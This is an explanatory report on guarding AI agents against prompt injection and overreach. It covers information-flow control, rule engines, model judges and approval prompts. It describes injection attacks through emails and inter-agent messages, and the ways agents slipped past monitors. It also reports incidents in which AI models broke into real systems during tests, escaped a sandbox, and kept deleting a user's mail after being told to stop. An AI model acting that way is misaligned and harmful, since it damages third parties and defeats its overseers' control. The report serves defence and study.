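1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a plan: find the plumber's latest email, extract the amount, and pay the plumber that amount.
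2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it untrusted. The privileged model never sees the contents.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the amount, $180. It also reads the hidden instruction, but it has no means of forwarding anything, and the plan contains no such step.
4. The interpreter prepares the payment. The payee comes from the user's approved list and the amount comes from the email.
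5. A policy checks the labels. One that requires a trusted payee, but accepts amounts of up to $500 from an email, lets the payment through. If the account number had come from the email, the policy would have refused.

The hidden text could still cause the quarantined model to return $480 instead of $180. CaMeL protects the choice of actions, and its policies limit which data those actions can use, but the labels do not show whether a figure is correct. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a stricter policy that forbids any payment whose payee or amount comes from an untrusted source. This would block the inflated payment, but it would also block payment of every bill that arrives by email.

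On AgentDojo, agents completed 77 percent of tasks with CaMeL and 84 percent without it, Tallam reports.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the model plan as it goes. FIDES labels the conversation as trusted or untrusted, and a single piece of untrusted text makes the whole conversation untrusted. After that, a policy blocks actions with serious consequences, such as bank transfers. To keep the conversation trusted, FIDES stores untrusted results in named variables, which the main model can pass to a tool without reading. In the plumber's case, the model would see a placeholder instead of the email's text.

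When the model's next step depends on what the text says, the model can send a question to an isolated model and restrict the form of the answer. For example, the question might be whether an email requests a meeting, with only yes or no accepted, which leaves an attacker almost no way to pass instructions through the answer.

Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o and measured the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

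| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Policy checks alone | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Under attack, the unprotected agent carried out 152 injected instructions. With policy checks, neither agent carried out any, once the researchers had removed cases that the benchmark scored wrongly. The checks provided the security, and FIDES recovered some of the usefulness lost because of them, except on travel tasks.

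The banking result matters most for a bill-paying agent. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and a policy that treats the file as untrusted will block the payment. The policy is meant to do this, but paying bills mostly means acting on other people's documents. Stronger models lose fewer tasks. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent.

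Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents give each other work, even if every agent uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, one agent retrieved job applicants' details from a database that also contained a hidden instruction. A coordinating agent put the results into a message to a third agent, which treated the entire message as its user's request and emailed the details to an attacker. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

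Across five models, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without protection, 0.2 percent when each agent used CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points. With multi-CaMeL, the drop for these two models was less than one point larger.

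GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that strong models no longer need it, because the benchmark's attacks may be weak and attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model tested in a large trial. Losing one task in seven is a lot to give up for protection against a rare event, though it is easier to justify for an agent that can empty a bank account than for one that drafts replies.

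Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Their software, CaMeLoT, maps every path the plan could take and tests each one against rules such as "never send money to an untrusted payee". If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and rewrites the plan. Because the map simplifies loops, CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### The difficulty of writing policies

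All these designs need someone to write the policies, and the right policy differs between users. Michael and Roesner (2026) observe in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that CaMeL and FIDES apply the same policies to everybody. A later system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and lets users override its defaults. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems that let users influence an agent's permissions, looking for three qualities: little effort for the user, rules with a formal basis, and enforcement that does not depend on an AI's judgement. No system fully achieved all three.

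Checking a policy can be as hard as writing it. The automatically generated report of who could reach what in Alhindi's team of five agents was 60,207 lines long.

An overly strict policy is also easier to notice than an overly generous one, because the agent fails at its work and the user complains, whereas extra access causes no trouble until somebody misuses it. Permissions are therefore likely to grow over time unless the provider regularly checks the log and removes those the agent hasn't used.

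### The break-ins during security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside company, was misconfigured and connected to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its released products.

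Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of the fictional target. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped when it realised the accounts were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

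Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It then thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had also dismissed good evidence that it was real and behaved recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model's caution was therefore a poor substitute for the missing barrier. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it also calls secure infrastructure "only one of several necessary layers of defense".

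The misconfiguration was hard to notice. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A test that takes much less work is to try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before each run and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment through a flaw in the only software that connected it to the outside, Alhindi writes. The models went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and California has since sued OpenAI over its safeguards. Alhindi uses the escape to argue for enforcing limits with code small enough to verify. This might well help against flaws in the barrier. It would not have helped Anthropic, whose problem was a wrong configuration that even flawless code would have enforced.

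It also would not have helped in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. The connection was permitted, and the harm came from how the model used it. The bill-paying agent can also misuse permitted access, by paying the plumber $480 for a $180 job. The plumber is on the approved list and the sum is under the cap, so only a check on that payment could stop it.

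## Checking actions as the agent runs

Suppose a user tells the bill-paying agent, "Pay the plumber for Tuesday's repair. He quoted $180." The plumber's emailed invoice is for $480, perhaps because he mistyped the figure or an attacker altered the email. The access limits would not stop the agent from paying $480.

### One payment, four checks

The first safeguard is the model's own training. The model might refuse to empty an account for a stranger, but paying a plumber is an ordinary request, so the agent starts work and opens the invoice.

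A classifier, a model that sorts its input into categories, can scan the email as it arrives and label it "suspicious" or "ordinary". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scans web pages, files and other tool results in this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the scanner leaves suspicious text in place and adds a warning telling the agent to distrust it and keep to the user's request. This could help if the invoice contains a hidden instruction, but not if it contains a mistyped figure, which looks like any other figure.

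The agent then proposes a tool call to pay the plumber $480. A rule engine, which is ordinary software, compares the call with written rules. One rule might flag any payment far above the plumber's earlier bills.

Finally, a second language model, the judge, compares the call with the user's request. It has a good chance of detecting that the user expected to pay $180. If the user had written only "pay the plumber", the judge would have had no figure to compare with the invoice.

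The checks on the call lead to one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | What happens to the $480 payment | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The bank sends it | The user may lose $300 |
| Deny | The software refuses the call and tells the agent why | A correct bill would go unpaid |
| Delay | The software holds the payment for a day and notifies the user | A correct bill may be late, and the user may miss the notice |
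| Ask | The software waits for the user's answer | The user may approve without looking |
| Rewrite | The software changes the amount to $180 | The plumber may have done $300 of extra work |

Rewriting an agent's action is safest when it only removes something, such as an attachment from an outgoing email. Changing a payment amount replaces the agent's guess with another guess. If the checks give different results, the provider can apply the strictest one, but then a false alarm from any one check can delay a legitimate payment.

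A check's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. Judging how well a check works requires both rates, because a check that flags everything has a miss rate of zero.

### Fixed rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules about agents. Each rule specifies an event that triggers it, the conditions to test, and the response. The software can stop the task, ask the user, take a preset action or make the model reconsider. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to their son, Bob. The user may also know other people called Bob, so the rule requires confirmation for any transfer to someone who is not a verified family member.

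A rule for the plumber's bill could look like this:

```
RULE unusual_payment
WHEN the agent proposes a payment
  IF the payee is not on the user's approved list
     THEN deny
  IF there is no earlier payment to this payee
     THEN ask the user
  IF the amount is more than twice the largest earlier payment to this payee
     THEN ask the user, and show both amounts
  OTHERWISE allow
```

If the plumber's largest earlier bill was $210, the limit is $420, and the software asks the user about the $480. An engineer can work out the decision for any payment in advance, and no wording in an email can change it. Rules are also fast. In Aravind's test, AgentWall averaged 0.2 milliseconds per decision.

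However, the rule doesn't check the bill against the quote, so it would allow a $400 charge for the $180 job and interrupt a correct $450 bill for a larger one. It also doesn't protect against dangers that nobody thought to write down.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and report that it stopped more than 90 percent of unsafe programs. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the result mainly shows that people can write rules for dangers they already know about. The researchers also inspected the code of the 333 programs the rules flagged and judged 58 of them harmless.

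In a second test, with a robot agent doing household tasks, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The share of safe tasks the agent completed fell modestly, from 58.6 to 54.3 percent.

A further experiment better shows how well rules work on new cases. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1, a strong model at the time, a tenth of the risky cases as examples and had it write the rules. On the remaining cases, those rules caught 87 percent of the risky code and 71 percent of the household hazards.

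### Model judges

A judge can apply a principle such as "do only what the user authorised" to situations that no rule mentions. The best-documented judge in wide use is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which approves actions in place of the user. It is a language model that works from written criteria, so it is both a classifier and a judge in the senses used here.

Claude Code automatically allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits to files inside the user's project. The classifier checks the rest, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. It reasons through the case step by step and decides again only if the first check flags the action.

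The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or its tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to approve a dangerous action. It removes the tool results because hostile text usually gets in through them. In the plumber's case, a classifier built this way would not receive the invoice, but it could still compare the $480 in the tool call with the $180 in the user's message.

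Anthropic also tried other designs. Adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

The company measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

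| | False alarms | Misses, real cases | Misses, artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the quick filter had flagged. The 17 percent figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

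In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. The request is related to that action but does not authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A payment judge could make the same mistake by treating "pay the plumber" as consent to any amount.

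### One check, many miss rates

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests about running computer systems. In each, the user's aim was clear, but the request did not fully specify what the agent could act on or how much risk it could take. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81 percent of those that went beyond what the user had authorized.

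This had two causes. The classifier never checked 37 percent of the 253 actions, because they were edits to files inside the project. Among the 160 actions it checked, it missed 70 percent of the harmful ones and falsely flagged 32 percent of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the kind of work tested and do not treat it as a contradiction.

The finding about unchecked edits is more useful for other agents. When the usual command for a clean-up job was unavailable, the agent often edited the underlying files directly, which had the same effect but bypassed the classifier. Checking only the "pay" tool would leave a similar gap if the bill-paying agent could also change a standing order or the plumber's stored account number.

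In August, Anthropic published newer results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the company placed one clearly dangerous command in each session. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of these commands, far more than the testers did. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples and shared some that worked with Anthropic. After Anthropic made changes, the miss rate across the shared examples and a separate set it never received fell from 12 to 7 percent.

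| Test of auto mode | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real cases | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, artificial leaks | 5.7% | |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81% | |
| Ji and colleagues, only the actions the classifier checked | 70% | 32% |
| Anthropic, obvious dangers planted in sessions | 11% | |
| Apollo Research, after the changes | 7% | |

Auto mode changed between the first and last of these tests, but differences in the difficulty of the cases probably explain more of the variation in results. A clearly dangerous command is easier to catch than an action that goes slightly beyond a vague request. A provider that reads "89 percent blocked" on a product page therefore still has to test the check on its own agent's work. For bill payments, that means testing it on a sample of real invoices that includes both plausible and absurd overcharges.

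### Effects that the command does not show

A check can also fail because it lacks the relevant facts. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", a command routinely used to delete temporary files before a program is rebuilt. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, and in some projects that could include the source code and its history. A check that reads only the command has to give the same result in every project.

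The Caper system runs the agent's command in a sandbox with no network connection before judging it. Caper records which files the command changed, which passwords or keys it read, and whether it tried to contact the internet. A model judge receives a short summary of these effects along with the user's request. If the judge approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper undoes them and tells the agent why so it can try another way.

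Wu and colleagues compared Caper with existing checks on two sets of tasks. The first has 682 ordinary programming requests that lead to harm if the agent carries them out carelessly. The second has 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, each paired with an otherwise identical task whose tool is harmless. The figures are percentages of tasks.

| Check | Harm, ordinary requests | Harm, hidden in a tool | Harmless twins blocked |
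|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 71.6 | |
| CARE (rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0 | 69.6 | 2.0 |
| TS-Guard (a guardrail model) | 18.8 | 94.1 | 8.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (a guardrail model) | 18.6 | 62.7 | 15.7 |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8 | 62.7 | 3.9 |
| Caper | 6.7 | 7.8 | 1.0 |

On the ordinary requests, the checks that read only text prevented at most a quarter of the harm. TS-Guard's result is especially poor given that *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* credits ToolSafe, the project TS-Guard comes from, with cutting harmful tool calls under attack by an average of 65 percent. A guardrail that does well on its developers' test may prevent very little harm on another.

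Caper's own judge could tell the hidden-harm tasks from their harmless twins only when it had a record of the observed effects, and making it stricter was not enough. Without that record, it let harm through in 17.6 percent of the hidden-harm tasks and blocked 62 percent of the harmless twins. When a model predicted the effects instead, harm fell to 3.9 percent, but the judge still blocked 62 percent of the harmless twins. Apollo's tests of auto mode led Anthropic to a similar remedy. Its main change was to give the classifier more facts, such as whether the destination of some code was public or private.

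These results favour the researchers' own system, and the researchers also built one of the two sets of tasks. They ran each task once and used an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's as the judge in auto mode. Neither set includes an attacker who knows about Caper. Even so, the gap on the hidden-harm tasks is too large for these limitations to explain.

Running the action first would do little to help the judge check the plumber's bill. The payment call already includes the payee and the amount, and nobody can roll back a real bank transfer after checking the result. The call doesn't show whether the user owes $480. To check that, the judge would need the quote, the earlier bills and perhaps the invoice, but the invoice is where an attacker would put instructions. The provider could have a simple program extract the amount and invoice number, as Alhindi did for the accounts team, and give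 the judge only those.

### Prompt injection with and without safeguards

Some developers publish prompt injection success rates in a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety test results. The rates vary greatly with the task. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that an attack on a restricted coding agent failed in all 200 attempts, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a computer by viewing the screen and clicking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

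Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5 percent of the time against the previous model, Opus 4.8. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

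Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to compare coding agents from two developers. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model. In real use, a successful attack would have led to serious harm, such as fraud or data theft.

| Model | Successful attacks, no action check | Successful attacks, with action check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
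| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |

OpenAI's Auto-review check stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. But the Claude models resisted more attacks without any check than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one. A model's training can therefore matter more than the check, at least for the kinds of attack in this test.

The comparison has limits besides Anthropic's funding. The attacks were first developed against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser software. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results. Zero successes in 720 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4 percent, or somewhat more because the attempts reuse scenarios.

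Many filters fail against determined attackers who adapt to them. Even a low miss rate per attempt gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If a check stops 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The provider can lower that chance by suspending the agent after repeated alarms. Auto mode similarly goes back to asking a person after an agent has three actions blocked in a row, or twenty in a session.

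A provider that relies only on a check is therefore assuming that nobody will find the cases the check misses. If somebody does, the spending cap and payee list still limit the loss. Anthropic says its auto mode does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the bill-paying agent's provider adds a check that catches 80 percent of wrong payments and falsely flags 0.5 percent of good ones. These rates sound respectable. Of the 200,000 payments a month, 100 are wrong and 199,900 are good:

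100 × 80% = 80 wrong payments caught, and 20 missed

199,900 × 0.5% ≈ 1,000 good payments flagged

80 ÷ (80 + 1,000) ≈ 7%

Only about 7 percent of the flagged payments are wrong, which is normal when harm is rare. Good payments outnumber wrong ones by almost 2,000 to one, so the check flags far more good payments than wrong ones, even though it flags only a tiny share of the good ones. If one payment in 20 were wrong, the same check would catch 8,000 wrong payments and raise 950 false alarms, so 89 percent of its flags would be correct.

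At the actual rate of errors, half of the flags would be real only if the check falsely flagged no more than 80 good payments a month. That is a false alarm rate of 0.04 percent, a tenth of the rate Anthropic reports for auto mode.

A count of blocked actions doesn't show how many were harmful. Anthropic says that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a blocked action, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session of 25 harmless actions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The classifier may be useful, but someone would have to examine the blocked actions to find out.

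A provider can make a check flag more readily, which reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Anthropic describes this as a "safety margin" around harmful requests. It set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting that its classifiers would block more harmless requests. The two stages of auto mode show how many false alarms it can take to prevent a few misses. If a payment check had the error rates of the quick filter alone, it would miss about 7 wrong payments a month and falsely flag about 17,000 good ones. With the reasoning step, it would miss 17 and falsely flag 800. The quick filter alone would therefore stop ten more wrong payments, worth $3,000 at the average loss of $300, but would raise about 16,000 more false alarms.

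The miss rate also counts every error equally, regardless of the amount lost. In the earlier example, 90 of the 100 wrong payments were for $50 and ten were for $2,550. Without a spending cap, the loss from the 20 missed payments is $26,000 of the $30,000 total if they include all ten large ones, and $1,000 if all 20 are small. A provider should therefore measure misses by dollar value as well as by number, and make the check more sensitive for large payments.

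### Blocking or asking

The provider still has to decide what happens to the 1,080 flagged payments. If the software blocks all of them, it prevents 80 losses of $300 each, or $24,000 in total. It also leaves about 1,000 legitimate bills unpaid. If each unpaid bill costs the user $25 in late fees and effort, the total is $25,000, so the check does slightly more harm than good.

Blocking a harmless action disrupts a coding agent much less than an agent that pays bills. When auto mode blocks a harmless action, the coding agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the job, so the false alarm leads to just one retry. An agent blocked from paying a plumber has no other way to complete the task.

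If the software asks users about flagged payments instead of blocking them, it sends 1,080 questions a month to 10,000 users, or about one per user every nine months. At a minute each, answering them takes users 18 hours a month in total. A good bill is paid as soon as the user approves it, so a false alarm causes far less trouble than it would if the software blocked the payment.

It may also prevent less harm. Since about 13 of every 14 questions concern a correct payment, a user who always says yes will usually be right. If users approve half of the 80 wrong payments that the check flags, those 40 go through along with the 20 that the check missed, and the monthly loss is $18,000 instead of $6,000.

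The provider can use different verdicts for different payments. The software could block a flagged payment if the account number has changed since the last bill, ask the user about one that is only larger than usual, and delay one that is not yet due. Similarly, auto mode's classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A fixed refusal suits actions that are rarely legitimate and impossible to reverse. For the larger group of payments that are probably fine, the result depends on how carefully the user reads the question.

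## Asking and warning the user

Before the bill-paying agent asks about a flagged payment, the provider has usually had the user accept terms at sign-up and displayed a standing notice such as "AI can make mistakes." Neither can identify which payment will go wrong, whereas an approval prompt concerns one particular payment, and the money stays in the account until the user answers.

### Terms at sign-up

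The best-known experiment on reading terms predates AI agents. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. An average adult would need 15 to 17 minutes to read its terms of service, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93 percent agreed. The terms included trick clauses, one of which required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98 percent of participants missed them.

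Real customers rarely read the terms, even though they may read more than people in an experiment, who have little at stake. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement. Most of those read only a small part of it. The researchers were testing the idea that a few careful buyers can protect everyone else, because sellers must keep their terms fair to win those buyers. One or two in 1,000 is probably too few for that. A more visible link is unlikely to help much, since Marotta-Wurgler says in NYU Law's *Focusing on the Fine Print* that making contracts more prominent did not significantly increase readership.

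If the bill-paying agent's 10,000 users behave like those shoppers, 10 to 20 of them will open its terms, and even they may not learn what they need to know. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as of November 2025. The terms were spread over 21 documents, and none clearly described the service's features. A warning that appears only in the terms will therefore prevent almost no harm, although a clause there may still determine who pays for it.

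### Standing notices

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a test of the familiar on-screen warning on 186 medical students. In each of three deliberately ambiguous cases, students chose between two diagnoses, then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the one they had not chosen. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time with the warning and 15.3 percent without it.

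This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of a change. The students also already gave ChatGPT's advice little weight, so the warning had little influence to reduce. Because the cases were ambiguous, the trial could not show whether a warning helps people catch an error.

Bo, Wan and Anderson, in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), found a more favourable result with 400 people. The participants answered logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of objects in photographs. They first answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was as likely to be bad as good, and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

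On the logic questions, the reminder raised the share of good advice that people followed from 66 to 71 percent, and the share of bad advice they rejected from 44 to 56 percent. Neither change was clear on its own, but together they showed a statistically significant improvement in telling good advice from bad. The reminder brought no such improvement on the estimates, and it did not significantly raise the accuracy of the final answers on either task. Each participant saw at most four reminders, and the researchers caution that people may learn to ignore a notice that never changes. A user of the bill-paying agent would see it 20 times a month.

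The content of the notice also matters. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews this research and finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one experiment it helped them detect errors in three kinds of task. Citing sources also helped, probably because it made checking easier. Explanations without sources made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong.

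Users of the bill-paying agent can't act on the warning "AI can make mistakes." A warning such as "The agent sometimes misses the decimal point on scanned bills, so compare the amount with the original" is more useful because it describes a specific error and how to find it. It would work even better if it appeared only next to payments from scanned bills.

A warning can also make people trust an agent more. *Are You Sure?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 303 people used agents that an attacker had turned against them. Three quarters were confident they could recognise AI risks, but only 2.7 percent correctly identified the deception. Security warnings often increased their trust in the agent, because the warnings made it seem open about its risks.

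### Why an approval prompt is both guardrail and disclaimer

Suppose an agent shows the user the prompt "Pay the plumber $480?" with yes and no buttons. The prompt is a guardrail because the agent doesn't pay until the user answers.

Asking the user to confirm a payment is also partly a disclaimer. When the user clicks yes, the provider gets a record that the user authorised the payment, which it can produce if the user complains later. Giving someone a chance to correct an error can also matter legally.

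If a user approves an agent's action without checking it, the provider gets the same record of consent as it would from a careful approval, but the approval doesn't prevent a mistake. A provider that mainly wants to protect itself therefore has a reason to ask about everything. Preventing wrong payments also requires the provider to consider whether the user is still paying attention.

A confirmation prompt is a guardrail only if software outside the model enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Her rule, like Lemkin's code freeze, was only text that the model read.

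### What agents ask, and whether the answer holds

Michael and Roesner published the most detailed study of agent permissions in July 2026. It covers 21 research systems from 2024 to 2026 and five commercial products, which they tested.

The 21 research systems differ widely in what they ask users. Six let users write rules in ordinary language, and five offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never". Three use security labels, and three accept formal rules or program code. Another five ask nothing and have an AI predict what the user would permit. One system offers two of these methods. Twelve systems enforce the resulting policy without relying on an AI's judgement, three of them by asking the user at the time. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

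To test the commercial products, the researchers created new accounts in May and June 2026 and, where they could, connected them to a mailbox or a folder. They tried every permission setting, gave the agents tasks, then withdrew the permissions and tried again.

| Agent | What the user can decide | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, as a chatbot | For each tool: always allow, block, or require approval | With approval required, it sometimes created an email draft without asking |
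| Claude Cowork | Whether to grant access to files, including deletion | Users could not withdraw a permission from an old session |
| ChatGPT, ordinary chat | Whether to approve each action | It asked every time, and users could not approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing | It used Gmail through its remote browser without asking |
| Codex | Whether to approve actions personally or let a model review them | The model reviewer covered either every tool in a session or none |

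In the email draft case, a log showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. A draft does little harm, and the user had asked for an email, but someone who has chosen "Needs approval" cannot predict which other actions the software will exempt. Companies change these products often, so a deployer should repeat the test on the current version by requiring approval for an action, requesting that action, and checking whether the agent waits.

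Approval can also fail after the user clicks, because the agent may carry out a different action from the one the user approved. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) cite research showing this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, and they propose tying each approval to the exact details on the screen. If the user approves $180 and the amount then changes to $480, the software has to ask again.

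### How often users say yes

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. That rate does not prove that users are careless. If the bill-paying agent asked about every payment, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.95 percent of them, because only one in 2,000 is wrong.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each session. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

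The testers would have added little to the automatic check. Auto mode would have let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. Using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, and the testers may have been less careful than real owners because the files were not their own. Anthropic's data from real use also favor auto mode, though less conclusively. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

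About 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point turned off all permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in one session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. The paper examined only reports of problems, so it cannot show how often automatic approval is harmless.

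Hossain and colleagues cite research that predates AI agents. These studies, from 2010 to 2013, found that people habitually accept consent boxes that resemble familiar ones, and that few users pay attention to the permissions an app requests at installation. They also found that a warning's design greatly affects whether people heed it.

Anthropic calls the loss of attention "approval fatigue". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people may keep approving because they have a deadline, and that repeated approval doesn't necessarily mean growing trust. An agent that learns permissions from past answers would wrongly treat approvals given out of fatigue or time pressure as preferences, and stop asking.

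### What the prompt should show

Users also approve bad actions because the approval prompt leaves out the reason to refuse. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so even a careful person might approve it.

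The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
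| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last version showed that the attachment came from the full invoice records and would go to the auditor, with the user's original instruction on the same screen. It included no recommendation on whether to approve.

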